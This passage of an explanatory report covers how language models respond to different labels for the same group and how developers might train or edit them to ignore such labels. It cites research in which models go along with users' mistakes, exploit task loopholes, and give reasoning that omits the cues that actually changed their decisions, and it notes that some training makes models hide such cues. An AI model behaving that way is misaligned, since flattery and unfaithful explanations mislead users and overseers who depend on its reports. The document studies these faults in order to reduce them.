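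Some prompts told the models to use "correct" or "natural" language. Others told them to sound progressive or conservative, or stated a related aim, such as using inclusive language or respecting traditional values. For pronouns, the models' choices under "correct" and "natural" were closest to their choices when told to sound conservative. For job titles, the results were mixed. When the comparison used the stated aims instead of the political names, the "correct" choices were almost always closer to the conservative ones.

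Watson and colleagues call this a conservative bias, but part of it may come from how common the words are. Singular "they" for a named person is still much rarer than "he" or "she", so a model will seldom use it unless the user asks for it. A request for inclusive language is nearly a request for the neutral word. Still, a user who asks only for correct English may get one side's usage without knowing it.

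Information about the individual had a much more consistent effect. Assuming the regression used the usual logistic scale, the fitted results imply that "they" had a share of about 4% in Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction, 7% after a general request for gender-inclusive language, and 80% after a note that the person uses they/them pronouns. In one version of GPT-3.5 trained with human feedback, the figures were about 5%, 75% and 90%. All these models are now old, and current ones may respond differently to a general request.

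A person's stated preference is also the best guide to what a model should call that person, and following it doesn't require the model to decide what a whole group prefers. If nobody has stated a preference, the model can use the most specific name it has good evidence for, such as "Yupik" instead of "Eskimo", or describe the relevant fact, as in "people without legal status". If a user asks for help editing an opinion piece that says "illegal aliens", the wording is up to the user. The model can point out how readers may take the phrase, but silently replacing it would change the position the writer appears to hold.

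## Training and editing models toward label-invariance

A developer who wants a model to rate Maria the same whether the prompt calls her an "undocumented immigrant" or an "illegal alien" can intervene at several points, from the training data to the final prompt. Researchers designed nearly all of the available methods to reduce differences between groups, or to make models ignore cues such as a user's opinion. No published experiment appears to have trained a current model on pairs of labels for the same people, so some of what follows is inferred from related cases.

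### Adding copies with the label swapped

In counterfactual augmentation, the developer copies a training example, swaps the group label and keeps the correct answer. If a file describes an "undocumented immigrant" who paid her rent, the copy describes an "illegal alien" who paid her rent. Once every file has such a copy, the choice of label no longer helps predict who pays.

Automatic swaps need exceptions. A program that replaces "alien" everywhere will garble reviews of films about extraterrestrials and misquote politicians who used the word. Demir and colleagues' program, which swaps words for race and gender, exempts quotations, computer code and phrases such as "Black Friday" and "White House". A developer working with labels would also have to leave out examples in which the answer depends on the word itself, such as a decision to remove a post because it contains a slur.

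Garg and colleagues tried augmentation on a toxicity classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They took a list of identity terms such as "gay" and "Muslim", used 35 in training and kept others for testing. They then measured the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity when one term replaced another in a short harmless comment. Augmentation reduced this gap only from 0.140 to 0.127 on the trained terms. On a set of artificial sentences, the gap grew from 0.180 to 0.226. One likely reason is that augmentation corrects each copy of a comment separately and never compares their outputs.

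They also tested "blindness", which replaces every listed term with the same placeholder. This makes the gap zero for listed terms but doesn't help with unlisted ones. The blind classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Muslim" the same 61% chance of being toxic. It gave "Some people are Christian" 16%, because "Christian" was not on the training list.

Hiding group labels from a model also hides which group the text is about. To address label effects, a developer could instead replace every label for immigrants without papers with "person without legal status", which would remove differences in wording but still identify the group. That would still require a complete list of labels, and it would be useless for moderation, where the original word matters.

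### Penalising different answers

A more direct method changes the training objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = task loss + λ × distance between the outputs under labels a and b

The task loss measures how wrong the model's answer is, and λ sets the weight of consistency relative to accuracy. In Garg and colleagues' version, called logit pairing, the distance is the absolute difference between two logits, where the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)).

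In an invented example, a model gives Maria a 76% chance of paying on time when her file calls her an "undocumented immigrant" and 62% when it calls her an "illegal alien". She did pay on time. If the original file says "undocumented immigrant", the usual task loss is −ln 0.76, or 0.27. The logits of the two probabilities are 1.15 and 0.49, so the distance between them is 0.66. With the distance weighted by λ = 1, the total loss is 0.27 + 0.66 = 0.93.

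A model that answered 70% under both labels would have a task loss of 0.36 and no penalty. With λ = 1, its total loss would be lower than the first model's, so training would favor it even though its prediction for the original file is slightly worse. With λ = 0.05, the first model's total would be 0.31, so training would favor keeping the label effect. The two totals are equal at a λ of about 0.12.

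The penalty is zero whenever a model gives the same answer under both labels, whether that answer is 62% or 5%. Only the task loss trains the model to make the shared answer accurate.

In Garg and colleagues' experiment, the penalty worked far better than augmentation on the terms used in training, but not on new ones.

| Method | Gap on trained terms | Gap on held-out terms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
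| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The strongest penalty removed almost 99% of the gap on the terms used in training and about 16% on other terms. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but among toxic comments that mentioned an identity, the classifier missed 83 that the original had caught and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic only because of the group they named.

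Garg and colleagues tried to prevent this by applying the penalty only to harmless comments. The model still gave nearly equal scores when they swapped terms in toxic comments, because training had made its vectors for the identity terms almost alike. Similarly, a model penalised for rating a person differently under a slur and its neutral counterpart might learn nearly the same vector for both words, and then fail to recognise the slur in an abusive post.

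### Consistency training in current models

An assistant answers in text, so the distance between two answers is harder to define. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) compares two solutions. The first takes the model's own answer to a "clean" prompt and trains it to give the same answer when the prompt also contains an irrelevant cue. The second trains the model to bring its activations on the two prompts closer together over the text that ends both prompts.

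The researchers tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong answer. The methods were about equally effective at making the models less likely to go along with the user. But in one Gemma model, training on answers moved the activations for the two prompts further apart. A model can therefore learn to give matching answers without representing the two prompts more similarly.

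This kind of training assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. A developer can delete a user's opinion from the prompt, but Maria's profile has to mention her immigration status somehow if the question depends on it. The developer would have to choose a reference label, and the model's answer under that label might already be biased.

Rate matching avoids this problem. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, have the model answer each version of a prompt many times and record how often it shows one chosen behaviour, such as approving an application. Each answer then earns a reward:

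reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

Here p is the approval rate for that version, p_ref is the target rate, and T is 1 if the answer approves and 0 if it doesn't. If the model approves Maria 60% of the time under one label and the target is 80%, an approval gets a reward of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and a rejection gets 0.2 × (−0.6) = −0.12, so training raises the approval rate. The target can be the average across all labels, which avoids having to decide which label is neutral. Imran and colleagues instead used the clean prompt as the target.

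Training on one kind of misleading cue also reduced the average influence of five other kinds in both models tested. The training needed only 64 questions, but the model had to answer each version of a question 128 times.

Ordinary post-training can increase the differences that these methods try to reduce. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on conversations that never mention people, then trained it to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer. The model's answers became more helpful, but they also differed more between Black and white people and between women and men.

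The reward model was part of the cause. On average, it scored the same answer about 0.24 points higher when the prompt named a white or male person. That constant preference did no harm, because training compared answers only within the same prompt. But the reward model also gave a bonus, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, to answers the language model had written for the prompt they were scored with. This bonus taught the language model to tailor its answers to the group.

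In the most successful of the four remedies, a program rewrites the answers to the prompt about a man so that they refer to a woman, and the reward model scores them alongside the original answers about a woman. The program also does the reverse, and training penalises any difference between the average scores. A simpler remedy, which matched the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, did well on forced-choice tests but much worse in free text. All four remedies slowed the growth of the differences without stopping it.

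A developer could easily check a reward model for label effects by having it score the same answer to two versions of a question, one that says "illegal alien" and one that says "undocumented immigrant".

Consistency training can also spread a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained 108 models to misbehave and then applied seven consistency methods. The methods usually reduced some faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a task. However, they more often increased than reduced the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes, which fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The faults were artificial, so these rates may not apply to ordinary models. The results still show that a developer has to compare Maria's matching ratings with her actual payments, because the model may now give the harsher rating under both labels.

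### Shifting a direction inside the model

Developers can also edit a model's activations while it runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, with models that decided whether to invite job applicants to an interview.

To find a direction for race, they averaged the model's activations over texts about Black people, did the same for texts about white people, and subtracted one average from the other. They rescaled the result and gave it a length of 1, which produced a direction u. Then they replaced every activation v, in every layer, with:

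v′ = v − (v · u − m) × u

The product v · u is the activation's position along the direction, and m is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit moves every text to the midpoint, so its position along the direction no longer indicates race. The researchers treated gender the same way.

Each prompt contained an instruction not to discriminate and a real résumé with the name changed. In a simple setting, the four open models tested showed almost no bias. When the researchers added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral Small invited Black applicants 11 percentage points more often than white ones with the same résumé. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

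In the four open models, the edit usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. The share of applicants that the models accepted in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points.

Karvonen and Marks found the directions using invented scenarios, but the edit also worked on résumés that signaled race only through affiliation with a college, such as the historically Black Howard University. This suggests that names and colleges act partly through the same internal representation of race, as the shared-category hypothesis predicts.

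### Why a race direction can miss a label effect

A direction that separates two groups may not separate two labels for the same group. Suppose a model represents a text by two coordinates, x and y, where x depends on the group and y depends on how approving the label is. With invented numbers, the model's rating is 70 + 0.5x + 2y.

| Text | Position (x, y) | Original rating | After removing the group direction | After removing the label direction |
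|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, neutral label | (4, 1) | 74 | 72 | 71 |
| Group 1, harsh label | (4, −2) | 68 | 66 | 71 |
| Group 2, neutral label | (−4, 1) | 70 | 72 | 67 |

Comparing the neutral labels for the two groups gives a direction along x. Moving every text to the midpoint, x = 0, removes the 4-point group effect but leaves the 6-point label effect. To remove the label effect, the developer has to compare texts that differ only in the label for group 1, which gives a direction along y with its midpoint at −0.5. After moving every text to that midpoint, both labels for group 1 get 71, but the 4-point gap between the groups remains.

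Real representations have thousands of coordinates, and a direction found from one pair of labels will reflect every difference between those two phrases, including how official or rare they sound. The developer could average the differences over many pairs, such as labels for immigrants, illnesses and nationalities, and check whether the averaged direction works on pairs left out of the average. If it didn't, each pair would probably need its own edit.

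The edit could also remove information the model needs. A model used for moderation, for example, has to detect contempt. Applying the edit only when the model rates a person would be safer. If a label mainly changes what the model infers about the writer's politics, the direction to edit would be the one that represents the writer, and a developer would find it by varying the writer as well as the label.

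### Training on the preferences of a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change the preferences behind a model's choices. They simulated a citizens' assembly in which language models played citizens whose age, job, income and other traits came from US Census data. The assembly chose between pairs of outcomes, and the researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match the assembly's distribution of preferences.

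On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its preferences on US policy had been close to those of other language models but moved away from them, and the researchers describe its political bias as visibly reduced.

Training a model on a simulated assembly's answers does not automatically remove label effects. Real citizens respond to labels, and language models playing citizens may too. If the simulated assembly preferred to save "undocumented immigrants" over "illegal aliens", the fine-tuned model would learn that preference more precisely. A developer could ask the assembly each question once with each label, then train the model to give the average answer under both. If 70% of the assembly chose a policy under one label and 50% under the other, the target for both would be 60%. The experiment did not include such pairs, and averaging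 would not show which answer is right.

### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is to instruct the model directly. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language* describes a test of 14 models on 60 prompts about alcohol and drug use. Doctors checked the answers against official guidelines, which recommend, for example, "person with substance use disorder" instead of "addict". Special instructions reduced the share of answers containing stigmatising language from 35.4% to 6.3%.

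The hospital group reports that instructions reduced the likelihood of such language by 88%, which matches the fall in the odds from 0.55 to 0.07. The share of answers containing it fell by 82%, which is still a large improvement.

The study measured the words in the models' answers, not their judgments of patients. A model could replace "addict" with the recommended phrase and still advise less pain relief. The review *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* reports that the models were especially likely to use labels like "addict" when the user had done so. The instructions may therefore have stopped the models from repeating the user's words without changing how those words affected their advice. Researchers could test this by asking the models for treatment recommendations under both labels, with and without the instructions.

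Instructions have worked less well for decisions. Karvonen and Marks tried four, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. Every gap they found with realistic prompts occurred despite these instructions.

### Even wording and uneven judgments

Those results point to the main risk of every method here, which is that a model can learn to produce even-handed text about people while its judgments of them still differ.

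*Aligned but Blind* reports that post-training cut Llama 3 70B's share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1% when prompts asked how strongly it agreed that "black" went with guilt, weapons and other negative ideas. But in the pairing task described earlier, the same post-training made the model link "black" with such ideas more often. Hofmann and colleagues similarly found that models praised Black people but judged their dialect harshly.

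The researchers tried to make a smaller Llama model more aware of race, to test whether reading the words as colours caused the bias. At first, 97.3% of this model's pairings were biased. Copying in activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the figure to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as racial terms reduced it to 42.4%, somewhat below the 50% expected by chance. Fine-tuning also made the model more likely to avoid questions. When all layers were fine-tuned, the model failed to give a clear answer 16.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% before. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked just as well on the pairings, and the model failed to give a clear answer only 3.7% of the time.

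In this experiment, the bias fell when the model attended more to race, whereas Karvonen and Marks reduced it by removing racial information. The two results are compatible because race was already clear from the names on the résumés but not from the words in the pairing task. But pairing colour words is very different from judging a person. The fine-tuning may have changed how the model interpreted the question, and the experiment doesn't show that the model would treat any applicant more fairly.

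A model's caution may depend on whether it recognises the label, so a model that has learned to respond cautiously to "illegal alien" might not do so with a newer or less familiar label for the same people.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether a label changed its judgment. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. Some training makes this worse. When Imran and colleagues trained models to reproduce their whole answer to the clean prompt, the models became less likely to mention a misleading cue, even when it had changed their answer. Rate matching largely avoided this because it rewarded only the final choice, not the explanation.

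### A test protocol

A convincing test has to use labels that were left out of training, because Garg and colleagues found that a penalty that almost eliminated the gap on trained terms barely reduced it on others. The developer should hold out both new labels for familiar groups and entire groups. For instance, if training uses labels for immigrants and for disabled people, the test could include another name for immigrants without papers and, for a new group, "sickler" and "patient with sickle cell disease".

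The test also needs a baseline for random variation. Let D be the average squared difference between two single calls that use different labels, and let N be the average squared difference between two calls that use the same label, averaged over both labels. If the random variation in each call is independent, then:

average squared label effect = D − N

This measures label-invariance better than a plain average because effects in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose D is 73 and N is 9 before training (invented numbers). The typical label effect is then √(73 − 9), or 8 points. If D is 13 and N is still 9 after training, the effect has fallen to 2 points. Without subtracting N, the estimate would be √13, or about 3.6 points. The developer has to measure N again after training, because D also shrinks when a model's answers merely become less random.

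Training can change a model's answers regardless of its objective, so Imran and colleagues trained control models to be consistent between two copies of the same prompt. A similar control for labels would show how much of the improvement came from pairing different labels. For edits to a model's activations, the control would be a shift along a random direction.

Some outputs should change, and a model that ignored every label would fail on them. Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts into 1,737 where the answer should stay the same, 379 where it should differ, and 466 where either is acceptable. They admit that some of these decisions are debatable. A version for labels could include these items:

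| Change in the prompt | Correct result |
|---|---|
| "Undocumented immigrant" becomes "illegal alien" in Maria's profile | the same rating |
| The label stays, but Maria has missed three payments | a lower rating |
| "Undocumented immigrant" becomes "permanent resident" in a question about the right to work | a different answer |
| A neutral name becomes a slur in a post under review | possibly a different decision about the post, but the same view of the people named |

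Each test item should appear in several settings and in more than one format. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. When they put the same questions in everyday scenarios, only about a quarter of the models' strong preferences persisted. A label effect found with one template may likewise disappear in another setting without any training, and an effect that training removes from one template may remain elsewhere. The test should include free text because Demir and colleagues' simplest remedy looked good until the model had to write full answers.

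The developer should also rerun the whole test after any later training. Demir and colleagues' model began with small differences between groups, and ordinary training for helpfulness widened them.
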